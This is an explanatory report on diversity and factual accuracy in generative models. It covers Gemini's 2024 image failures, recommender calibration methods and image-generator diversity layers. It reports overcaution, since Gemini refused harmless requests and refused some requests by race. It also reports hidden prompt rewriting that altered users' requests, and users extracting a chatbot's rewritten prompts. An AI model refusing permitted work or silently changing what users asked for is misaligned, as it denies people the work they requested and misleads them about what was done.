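# Demographic diversity and factual accuracy in the outputs of generative models

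## What went wrong with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Prompts about people usually leave out most details of their appearance. The prompt "a doctor", for example, doesn't specify race or gender, so the model has to fill them in. Without intervention, models tend to show light-skinned people and, for many occupations, men. Since 2022, OpenAI, Google and other makers of image generators have added diversity layers, which are steps, mostly hidden from the user, that vary the race and gender of the people shown. These layers can make the pictures more varied, but they can also make them inaccurate when the request concerns people whose race or gender is a matter of record. The best-known example involved Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and was later cited in a US executive order.

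### The launch, the pictures and the pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024. *Bard's latest updates* offered the feature free of charge, in English, in most countries, and promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals". The chatbot passed requests to Imagen 2, Google's text-to-image model at the time. Google also applied filters to keep the system from drawing named people, which is probably why most of the later problems involved roles and groups (a pope, a soldier) rather than recognisable individuals.

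About three weeks later, users of the social network X began to post plainly inaccurate images. Quartz reported that one user who asked for an "image of a pope" got a female pope and a Black pope. AP described images of a Black woman as a US founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, and VentureBeat reported dark-skinned Vikings. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) includes some of the prompts. One user asked for an illustration of a 1943 German soldier. Another asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king", but the result was still inaccurate.

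Nearly all of this evidence consists of screenshots, which can leave out earlier instructions in the same conversation, and AP could not independently verify which prompts produced the pictures it described. But Google did not dispute the pattern. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company acknowledged inaccuracies in some historical depictions on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation.

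*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes two problems. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had begun to refuse harmless requests that it misread as sensitive.

### Two faults, and the terms for them

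To illustrate the first fault, Raghavan said that a user who asks for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may well want a range of people. But a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the request describes. The dog-walker request is an open prompt, meaning that it neither states nor implies any demographic attribute. The requests for the teacher and the historical setting are fixed prompts, because the wording or the history determines an attribute.

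*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a test set built around the difference between open and fixed attributes, and classifies the reasons an attribute can be fixed. The word itself may specify the attribute, as "actress" does. An institution's rule may fix it, since only a baptised man can become pope. The record of a known group may also fix it, as with presidents of the United States, none of whom had been a woman. These reasons fix a particular attribute, seldom everything about the person. For example, DivBench treats "pope" as fixed for gender but does not list it as fixed for race.

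The two popes in the Quartz report are therefore different sorts of mistake. A female pope contradicts a rule of the Church. VentureBeat objected that there has never been a Black pope, but that is a claim about past popes, and a request for "a pope" with no name or date does not specify one of them. The error in the image of the German soldier of 1943 is much less open to dispute, because the prompt included the date.

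Some requests imply the ethnic mix of a crowd without determining what any one person in it should look like. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, gave the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and in Tokyo, which look realistic only if the crowd has roughly the ethnic make-up of the city. The crowd as a whole could be inaccurate even though no single passer-by would be an error.

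Friedrich and colleagues also named the two ways of getting this wrong. Over-diversification means varying an attribute that the request fixes, which is effectively the first fault Raghavan described. Under-diversification means using a narrow default when the request leaves the attribute open. A diversity layer tries to increase representational diversity, the range of demographic groups shown either within one picture or across the several pictures that a system returns for one request.

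Demographic diversity can conflict with two kinds of fidelity, and the Gemini complaints involved both. Factual fidelity is agreement between the picture and what is known about the people or event, which the pictures of a multiracial Wehrmacht lacked. Prompt fidelity is agreement between the picture and what the user wrote. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions users who asked for straight couples and received gay couples. Those pictures didn't match the prompts, but they weren't historically false, since gay couples exist. The two fidelities usually go together, but they can conflict in fiction. A novelist who asks for a female pope wants a picture that contradicts the historical record, and a system that "corrected" her request would give her an accurate picture she couldn't use.

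The second fault, the refusals, is harder to classify because a refusal produces no picture in which to count people. The reports also describe two different kinds of refusal. AP tested Gemini on the day of Raghavan's post and found that it declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, in one instance on the ground that it did not want to spread misinformation. These refusals look like general caution about politics. The refusals that angered people on X applied to some groups and not others. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, a request for a glamour shot of a couple worked for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" but not for white people. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* relayed a screenshot in which a user asked for a white family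 and got the reply "I'm unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", although a request for a Black family worked.

Excess caution explains the first group well enough, but it does not by itself explain why the caution fell on one race. Raghavan did not address this beyond writing that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict "any particular group". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* traced the failure to draw white men to the same mechanism that produced the historically inaccurate soldiers. If that is right, the two faults are more closely related than Google's account suggests.

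Some of the posts claimed more than the evidence supports. A former Google employee, in a post quoted by Quartz, wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge that white people existed. A reporter at The Verge then tried "an American woman", one of the prompts that had started the row, and the results included two white-looking women, according to the part of the article reprinted on downes.ca. This shows that Gemini could produce pictures of people who looked white, but one prompt from one tester isn't enough to estimate how often it did.

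The critics also disagreed about who had been wronged. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational", and others on the right saw an effort to remove white people from history. Ars Technica quoted a nearly opposite complaint from The Verge, that some of the pictures "were essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination". A picture of a Nazi army with Asian and Black soldiers misinforms viewers about whom the Nazis persecuted. Both complaints rest on the same factual error, and a system that got the facts right would have avoided both.

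### What Google said and what others inferred

Raghavan was vague about the mechanism. He described Google's "tuning" of "this feature in Gemini", which could mean further training of a model, written instructions to the chatbot, or both. His post did not mention prompt rewriting, in which a system alters the user's request before it reaches the image generator. Most press coverage at the time nonetheless gave prompt rewriting as the mechanism, based on evidence of mixed quality.

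The earliest sign that Gemini was rewriting users' prompts came about a week after the launch. According to McKay, in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, AI specialist Peter Gostev published a prompt that got Gemini to display the text it submitted for image generation, and he saw that the modified text explicitly added different ethnicities. Ars Technica was more cautious, writing that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", based partly on another user's similar trick and partly on what OpenAI was already known to do. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also traced the problem to how the chatbot handled requests before passing them to Imagen 2, but noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions in question. Platformer stated the rewriting as fact and advertised a podcast interview in which Demis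 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why Gemini did it.

The most detailed and most partisan account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an openly hostile article in Pirate Wires that relied on unnamed Google employees. They said the chatbot sent each request for a picture to a second, smaller language model that was used only to rewrite it. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.

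Gemini very probably rewrote users' prompts. The accounts agree that words for race and gender were added after the user had finished typing, and there was a public precedent. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for its generator DALL·E that took effect when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'". The accounts still call for some caution, because a chatbot that a user has coaxed into reciting its instructions may invent them, and some of the sources are anonymous and quoted in a polemic. Solana is the only source for the number of models involved and for the claim, made by one of his sources, that the team spent about half of its engineering hours on diversity.

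It is also unclear whether Google foresaw the problem. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, blamed "not thorough testing" (Fortune, 2024). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that the people at Google probably had not had the resources to do it in the time available. Solana's sources said instead that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they are right, Google launched despite the warnings, and more testing would not have prevented the failure. No named source has backed their claim. Still, Gostev's post shows that an outsider could find the added ethnicities within days, so Google could have found them too.

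Later papers have confused some of the facts. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the pictures to Imagen 3 and date the suspension to 23 February. Raghavan named Imagen 2, and the pause began on 22 February, the day before Google published its explanation. Google used Imagen 3 when it brought the feature back.

### Why makers intervene at all

Google's public reason for adjusting the model was the range of people who use it. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, wrote during the controversy that the company designed image generation to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts. Platformer explained that the chatbot has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them.

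The other reason is what the models do by default, which researchers had measured before Gemini could generate images. For the 2023 paper *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues requested portraits for 146 occupations from DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. They used software to caption the pictures and counted the gendered words. Women made up 47% of US workers in these occupations, but 38% of the gendered mentions for the older Stable Diffusion, 33% for the newer one and 20% for DALL·E 2.

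A second analysis in the same paper shows that the models greatly exaggerated inequalities in the labour market rather than just mirroring them. Luccioni and colleagues sorted the pictures into clusters by visual resemblance, using reference images whose prompts had named a gender and an ethnicity. They then ranked the occupations by their real share of women and divided the ranking into fifths. In the middle fifth, where women hold 47.1% of the jobs, the clusters associated with "woman" contained 32.2% of the older Stable Diffusion's pictures and 6.0% of DALL·E 2's. In a separate ranking by share of Black workers, the top fifth of occupations averaged 22.1%, but the clusters associated with "Black" contained 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures for those occupations.

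The researchers collected the DALL·E 2 figures in 2023, after OpenAI had announced its diversity technique. They could reach the system only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether any prompt rewriting was active. If it was, it did little for these prompts. The Stable Diffusion figures, which come from open models, are the safer guide to what happens without intervention.

Part of the skew comes from the training pictures, which Luccioni and colleagues trace to the web. Some comes from attempts to clean them. OpenAI found that filtering explicit material out of DALL·E 2's training data had made the bias worse. The skew can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention demographics. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 twenty times for "a successful person" and could read the longer prompts the system wrote from that request. Those prompts described tailored suits and city skylines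 but didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, yet all twenty pictures showed someone who appeared white, male and young.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), found that stereotypes persisted even when users explicitly requested the opposite, and despite the makers' guardrails. Google, with users all over the world, therefore had a real defect to correct in early 2024. Hassabis called its remedy a "well-intended feature" that the company had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024).

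### The return, and the default since

Hassabis said on 26 February that pictures of people would return within a few weeks (Reuters, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*, 2024), but Google did not announce their return until 28 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In *New in Gemini*, Google introduced Imagen 3 and said that paying subscribers would be the first to be able to generate pictures of people, starting in English. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or depictions of minors. It credited "improved evaluation sets", clear product principles, and exercises in which testers try to provoke failures, but the announcement did not describe any of these or explain how the system now decided when to vary the people in a picture. The feature began to reach some free users in about February 2025 (Li, *Imagen 3 people generation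 starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

Two audits from 2026 suggest that Google's models still have the narrow default, as much as other companies' models do. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent four bare prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic") to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 400 times each. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures as white and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. In Google's pictures 93.7% of the people were women, while in OpenAI's 70.6% were men, although the prompt with "someone" produced mostly women from OpenAI's model.

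The race figures probably overstate the sameness somewhat. They depend on a program that assigns race from a face, and when Balestri measured skin colour directly, it was darker and more varied in Google's pictures than in OpenAI's, partly, it seems, because of warm make-up on the many women. Balestri also used the interfaces that Google and Microsoft sell to developers, and the Gemini app may treat a prompt differently. Even so, the prompts were about as open as prompts can be, and the pictures largely lack the variety that Google promised for such prompts in 2024.

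In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a surname or a place in the United States, and generated 100 pictures for each prompt. They compared the results with census figures for the same occupation, surname or place. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo strayed furthest from the census overall and produced the widest range of skin tones.

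## How do recommender systems add diversity to a list?

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or articles an online service shows each user. Ranking items by relevance alone tends to produce a narrow list, a problem researchers were working on long before image generators existed. Google has said little about how Gemini varied the people in its pictures, but papers on recommenders give exact formulas for adding variety, and some measure what is lost by doing so.

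Most methods add diversity after the system has scored the items. The system first retrieves a set of candidates from the catalogue, and a model gives each one a relevance score, often an estimate of how likely the user is to choose it. Without another step, the user would see the top-scoring items in order. Re-ranking adds a last stage, in which a second algorithm reorders the scored items, or selects different ones, to serve another aim such as variety. This algorithm uses only the scores and some labels on the items, so a company can add it to almost any recommender.

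The size of the candidate pool limits what re-ranking can do. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed 53 papers and found that the pool most often holds the 100 top-scoring items. A smaller pool keeps low-scoring items out of the final list but leaves fewer ways to vary it.

### Why the most accurate list is a narrow one

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, uses the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Suppose the service has no other information, and the viewer's next choice follows the same odds. The service will be right 70% of the time if it always predicts a romance, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30%. A designer who cares only about accuracy should therefore never recommend this viewer an action film.

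Real services have some information about individual films, but that may not be enough to get an action film onto the list. The chance that the viewer plays a given film is the chance of choosing its genre multiplied by the chance of choosing that film within the genre. Steck estimated from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular. But this viewer is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to choose romance as action. The tenth romance is therefore still more likely to be played than the top action film, so the ten most probable films are all romances.

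Even when all the model's probabilities are correct, sorting by them can give every place to the majority interest. In Steck's MovieLens experiment, documentaries made up about 3% of what the tenth of users with the least representative recommendations had watched, but almost none of their top 50 recommendations. The exaggeration that Luccioni and colleagues measured in image generators looks similar, though it may have other causes.

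The 58% figure also depends on judging each recommendation separately. If the viewer wants an action film tonight, ten romances are no use, but a list of seven romances and three action films has something for either mood. Two older approaches from text search score a list higher for this kind of breadth.

### Avoiding repetition and covering interests

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance. It builds a list one document at a time, and each new document should be relevant to the query but unlike the documents already chosen. The next document is the one with the highest value of

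λ · Sim₁(Dᵢ, Q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here Q is the query, Dᵢ is a retrieved document that is not yet on the list, and Dⱼ stands for each document already on it. Sim₁ measures relevance to the query, and Sim₂ measures similarity between two documents. The rule penalizes a candidate only for its similarity to the closest match on the list. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and novelty. At 1 the rule gives the ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0 it considers only novelty.

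Suppose a romance already heads the list. A second romance has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while an action film has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.7, the second romance scores 0.616 − 0.27 = 0.346 and the action film scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the action film comes next. With λ at 0.9, the second romance comes next because it scores 0.702 and the action film scores 0.53.

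Carbonell and Goldstein thought users should be able to adjust λ. They suggested starting a search at about 0.3 to get an overview, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on the important parts. Their evidence from users was slight. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose the new method over standard ranking for a search task.

The rule makes no reference to how much of each kind of item the user wants. It penalises near-duplicates, whatever they happen to be. Intent-aware methods add some of the missing information. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, explain them with the search query "jaguar", which could refer to a cat, a car or an operating system. The search engine can't tell which one the user means, so it tries to include at least one good result for each. An intent-aware recommender treats the user's past interests in the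 same way, and measures how well a list covers them:

coverage = Σₐ p(a|u) · [1 − Πᵢ (1 − p(i|u,a))]

The sum runs over interests a, and p(a|u) is the weight of that interest for user u. The term p(i|u,a) is the probability that the user would choose item i when pursuing interest a. The product is the probability that the user would choose none of the items on the list, and the square bracket is the probability that they would choose at least one. The full method combines this coverage with the relevance scores.

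Each additional song from a genre adds less coverage than the one before, so the list need not match the user's proportions. Kaya and Bridge describe a listener who plays jazz 70% of the time and rock 30%. If every song has a 40% chance of suiting someone in the mood for its genre, ten songs chosen for coverage alone will be six jazz and four rock. If the chance is only 5%, all ten will be jazz, because even a tenth jazz song adds more coverage than a first rock song would. The mix depends on how likely a song is to suit someone in the mood for its genre, as well as on how much the listener likes each genre.

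### Matching a target

In recommender research, calibration means matching the mix of categories in a list to a target mix. Steck takes the target mix, p, from the user's history, which is 70% romance and 30% action in the example, and calls the mix in the recommended list q. A film in several genres counts partly towards each, and a designer can give more weight to recent viewing or to the top of the list.

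To measure the gap between the two, Steck uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g|u) · log [ p(g|u) / q̃(g|u) ]

The sum runs over genres g. The divergence is zero when the list matches the target exactly, and is especially sensitive to genres with small shares. Recommending a genre 1% of the time to someone who watches it 2% of the time counts as a larger error than recommending one 49% of the time to someone who watches it 50% of the time.

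The formula uses q̃, a slightly smoothed version of q, because the divergence would be infinite if the list left out a genre the user had watched. Steck mixes in a little of the target p, setting q̃ = (1 − α) · q + α · p with α = 0.01. For a list of ten romances, this raises the share of action from zero to 0.3%, so the divergence is large but finite.

The table shows what happens as action films replace romances in the 70/30 viewer's list of ten. Steck gives the divergences for the lists with two, three and four action films, and the others follow from the same formula. The middle column extends the earlier calculation, which gave 70% and 58%.

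| Romance : action | Chance that a recommendation matches the genre of the next choice | Divergence from 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 70% | 1.134 |
| 9 : 1 | 66% | 0.149 |
| 8 : 2 | 62% | 0.028 |
| 7 : 3 | 58% | 0 |
| 6 : 4 | 54% | 0.021 |
| 5 : 5 | 50% | 0.081 |

Each action film lowers accuracy by the same four percentage points, but the first removes most of the divergence and the third removes very little. A designer can therefore remove most of the divergence with a smaller loss of accuracy by stopping short of perfect calibration.

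The last row shows how calibration differs from diversity in the sense of spread. With only two genres, the most diverse list is half romance and half action, but it is less accurate than the calibrated list and reflects this viewer's taste less well. If the catalogue has other genres, a designer could increase the spread further by adding children's films and documentaries that the viewer has never shown any interest in. Diversifying a list requires only a way to tell whether two items are alike, while calibrating it requires a set of categories, a label for every item and a target that someone has to choose. A recommender can usually estimate a target from the user's history, but an image generator that receives a bare prompt from a stranger cannot.

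Steck's full objective is to choose the list I that maximises

(1 − λ) · s(I) − λ · C(p, q(I))

where s(I) is the sum of the relevance scores. Here λ is the weight on calibration, whereas in maximal marginal relevance it is the weight on relevance. A service could not check every possible list, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten films from 100. Steck instead uses a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever film improves the objective most. For the 70/30 viewer, if only calibration counted, it would pick a romance, an action film, two romances, an action film, three romances, an action film and a romance. The action films are spread through the list, so a viewer who reads only the first few titles still sees a mixture.

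Steck also offers a guarantee that the greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score, although the guarantee strictly applies to a substitute objective that leads the greedy algorithm to the same choices. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, point out two further limits. The guarantee applies only if every position on the list counts equally, but people pay more attention to the top. Also, a score that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be positive or negative, so "63% of the best score" may have no clear meaning. They replaced the divergence with a measure that is never negative and proved that a greedy algorithm reaches at least two-thirds of the best possible calibration when attention declines down the list and each item has a single genre. Their paper contains no experiment testing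 whether users would notice the difference.

### What calibration costs in practice

Steck measured how calibration affects accuracy, using MovieLens data for about 140,000 users. The test hid some of the films each user had played and checked what share of them the system recommended, a measure called recall. Without calibration, the top ten recommendations had a recall of 0.209 and an average divergence of 0.677. With λ at 0.5, divergence fell by 60%, to 0.274, while recall fell by 5%, to 0.199. With λ at 0.99, divergence fell to 0.054, but recall fell to 0.090, less than half its value without calibration.

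Longer lists have more room for minor interests. For the top 50 recommendations, setting λ to 0.95 cut the divergence from 0.185 to 0.037, while recall fell only from 0.464 to 0.453. Steck therefore suggested raising λ gradually down the list, so that the top stays close to the original ranking and minor interests appear further down.

Steck computed these results offline, from old records, without showing anyone a new list. An offline test counts a recommendation as correct only if the user played the film. It doesn't count an action film that the user would have enjoyed but never came across, so it may overstate the real loss of accuracy.

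Most of the other evidence has the same weakness. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that 88% of the papers in their survey used offline evaluation, and only one reported a test on a live service. In that test, Klimashevskaia and colleagues calibrated for popularity, matching the mix of well-known and obscure items to each user's habits. The service showed more of the less popular items, and users clicked on recommendations as often as before. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach take this as a sign that the trade-off may not always exist in practice. But this was one trial of limited length, and it did not involve genres.

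The few user studies in the survey also suggest that people may not mind calibration, or even notice it. In a test with 500 participants, Alves and colleagues gave low-budget and less popular films more exposure in recommendations. A well-tuned version changed what people chose without lowering their opinion of the recommendations, but they reported noticing the greater fairness only when the system told them about it. However, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration may make the list worse for some users even when average results improve, and that researchers have hardly studied this.

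They also found no settled way to choose λ. Most researchers try a range of values and apply one to all users, although a few adjust it for each user. The choice of divergence is also unsettled. In a benchmark of 57 distance measures on film data, four consistently did best, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence was not one of them.

### Choosing the target

Taking the target from the user's history seems neutral, but it can defeat the purpose. A user who has watched only romances will get a calibrated list of romances. Old preferences may no longer apply, and a new user has no history at all. Steck was aware that calibration could keep people inside their existing tastes, and proposed mixing the target with a second distribution, p₀, that gives every genre some weight:

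p̄(g|u) = β · p₀(g) + (1 − β) · p(g|u)

The second distribution could be uniform across genres, or it could be the average of all users. Either choice involves a judgment about what people ought to see, and β determines how much that judgment counts. Other researchers in the survey combined the user's history with a target that experts had set for the whole service.

The choice of categories also affects the results. Kaya and Bridge compared calibrated and intent-aware methods on film and music data, using either genres or "subprofiles" (groups of similar items in a user's history). Calibrated lists were fairly diverse, and some intent-aware lists were fairly well calibrated. An intent-aware method that used subprofiles gave the best balance of relevance and diversity, so genre labels were not the best description of what people liked.

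Spotify has replaced the historical target with one that it learns. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company balances music and podcasts on its Home page. Listening records lean heavily towards music, and people's interest in podcasts varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the device. Spotify therefore uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that usually picks the target mix of music and podcasts with the best predicted result in the current situation and occasionally tries another to learn from the response. The system then builds the page with Steck's objective and greedy algorithm and records whether the user streams anything. It tries another mix in 1.5% of cases, and it learned more from mixes close to the user's usual one than from random mixes.

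In a live test on users, Spotify compared this system with ordinary calibration to the previous 90 days of listening. The share of podcast recommendations that led to a stream rose by 36.6%, and the share for all recommendations rose by 3.93%. Total listening time rose by 1.28%. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025.

The gains are good evidence that a target should depend on the situation. They don't measure what is lost by calibrating, because the comparison group also got calibrated pages. Spotify has also changed the target's purpose. Steck wanted to protect a user's minor interests from an algorithm that pursued accuracy, whereas Spotify targets the mix that seems most likely to get an immediate response. That happened to help podcasts, but it would not protect a category that users rarely responded to. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge the focus on short-term engagement and plan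 to include longer-term satisfaction.

Re-ranking also takes computing time whenever the system produces a list. In *Fine-tuning for Inference-efficient Calibrated Recommendations*, Lesota, Bajko and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this by training the recommender further so that its lists are already calibrated. This is less convenient to adjust than a re-ranker, where the designer only has to change one number, λ.

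### When the list shows people

An image search engine also returns a ranked list, and for a query such as "CEO" it is a list of pictures of people. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected the top 100 Google image results for a range of jobs in July 2013. They paid online workers to label the gender of the people shown, and compared the results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics.

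On average, the results were fairly close to reality. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the pictures would show women. The results also seemed to exaggerate whichever gender was in the majority, though the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In male-dominated jobs, both effects lowered the share of women shown, while in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancelled out. The gap was much larger in some occupations. Women made up 27% of US chief executives but 11% of the pictures, according to the University of Washington's summary of the research (Langston, 2015). Pew Research Center (2018) later found that the share of women in image results for common jobs often differed from their actual share of those jobs.

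The average skew in image search was far smaller than the skew Luccioni and colleagues later found in DALL·E 2. The two studies counted people differently, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

Kay and colleagues then used re-ranking in an experiment, arranging real search results into sets of eight pictures with different proportions of men and women. Participants chose one picture to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation and rated the quality of the set. They tended to prefer pictures that matched the majority gender of the job, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or competent the people looked. A search engine trained only on its users' approval could therefore exaggerate the gender imbalance in a job, just as a recommender optimized for accuracy fills the list with romances.

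The pictures also slightly influenced what people believed. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations, then looked at a manipulated set of results two weeks later and estimated again. The new estimates still depended mostly on their original beliefs, which were quite accurate, but the pictures accounted for about 7% of the new estimate on average. The researchers measured this immediately after participants saw the pictures. They thought repeated exposure might have a larger effect but did not test that.

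The researchers outlined three policies for a search engine: accept or exaggerate the stereotype, match the real proportions, or show men and women equally. For chief executives, a search engine that left its results unchanged would show 11% women, one that matched the workforce would show 27%, and one that balanced the genders would show 50%. The researchers did not recommend any of these policies. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that people might reach different conclusions but should at least be "making conscious choices".

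*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues at Google Research, 2020) expresses this choice as a formula. It covers systems that select a few items from a larger pool, such as stock photographs for a presentation. The paper uses "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind and "diversity" for variety in attributes linked to social power, such as race and gender. A set counts as more diverse the closer it comes to a target distribution. This is closer to what Steck calls calibration than to what most recommender researchers call diversity, and it differs from representational diversity, which has no target. If the target for chief executives were 27% women, a set with equal numbers of men and women could score lower than a set with 27% women.

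For each attribute, the designer sets a lower and an upper bound on its share of the set. The lower bound might be the group's share of the population. Mitchell and colleagues did not say which bounds were right, and wrote that experts and a broad range of users should consider the choice carefully. The simplest score is 1 if the share reaches the lower bound and 0 if it doesn't, but a designer can also choose a penalty that grows as the share moves past the upper bound. The designer must also decide how to combine the scores for different attributes, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest.

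A set can meet the bounds and still be poor. Mitchell and colleagues describe picture results for "construction worker" that include several genders but show the men working on realistic modern sites and the women as toys, clip art or historical nostalgia. Separate targets for race and gender can also miss groups defined by both. If half the films in a set star Black men and the other half star white women, the set may meet both targets without including a film that stars a Black woman.

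For this reason they added a separate measure, inclusion, which scores how well the results represent a particular user. It runs from −1, for a stereotyped portrayal, to 1, for a close match. In their example, a 70-year-old woman with the darkest of six skin types searches for "scientist", and the system must pick two of three photographs, all of women. Two defensible ways of combining the scores lead to different choices. Averaging them selects a pair that includes the oldest scientist, who also has the lightest skin. Using the lowest single score leaves her out in favour of a much younger woman with darker skin.

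The researchers tested the concepts of diversity and inclusion in a survey about sets of stock photographs for eight occupations, and kept 491 valid responses. Respondents rated the sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive highest on both measures. But they rated the sets designed to be diverse without being inclusive as more inclusive than diverse, so the formal distinction only partly matches ordinary usage.

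The Google researchers' method starts from a pool of items already relevant to the query, and they state that the query affects what counts as a fair result. If someone searches for "work clothing" and gets women's clothes only in pink but men's clothes in many colours, the results reinforce a stereotype. If the search was for "pink womens' work clothing", the same women's clothes are what the user requested. The researchers described this difference between an open and a fixed request four years before Gemini's pictures of German soldiers, but the public record does not show whether the Gemini team used their work.

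## Where in an image generator is diversity added?

A developer can intervene at more points in an image generator than in a recommender, because the generator makes each item on request instead of choosing among existing ones. Suppose a user types an open prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter". A chatbot may rewrite the request first. A text encoder then converts the words into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their meaning. In a diffusion model, the type of generator used in most of the research on this subject, a neural network starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps, guided by the embedding, until only the picture remains. The system may also make several pictures and return only some of them.

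All of this depends on the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the developer can adjust before anyone types a prompt. Researchers or companies have tried diversity layers at each of these points. A layer's position affects what else changes in the picture and how easily an outsider can detect the change.

### The words of the request

OpenAI used the firefighter as an example when it announced its technique for DALL·E 2 in July 2022. It wrote that the technique worked "at the system level" but did not explain how. In an internal evaluation, the technique made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

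Users soon worked out the probable mechanism. One user, Andy Baio, typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts, where the generator treated them as the text of the sign. The generator receives a single string of text and cannot separate the user's words from the added ones. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes researchers who had also noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding "black" and "female".

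For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI used a language model, ChatGPT, to rewrite the user's request as a more detailed prompt for the image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), pictures of people in an early trial were mostly of young white women, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people. ChatGPT was supposed to do this only when the request was not already "grounded", OpenAI's word for a prompt with enough detail.

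OpenAI tested six versions of this arrangement. Each version gave ChatGPT either the original or the tuned instructions, then either sent the resulting prompt straight to the generator or had a second language model rewrite it again.

| Second rewriting step | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

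The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and they are meaningful only relative to each other. The second rewriting step helped much more than tuning the instructions did. Tuning alone gained 3.2 points over the untuned version, while the best version gained 16.3. OpenAI nonetheless released the version with tuned instructions and no second step, citing "latency, performance, and user experience trade-offs". A second language model would have made users wait longer for each picture.

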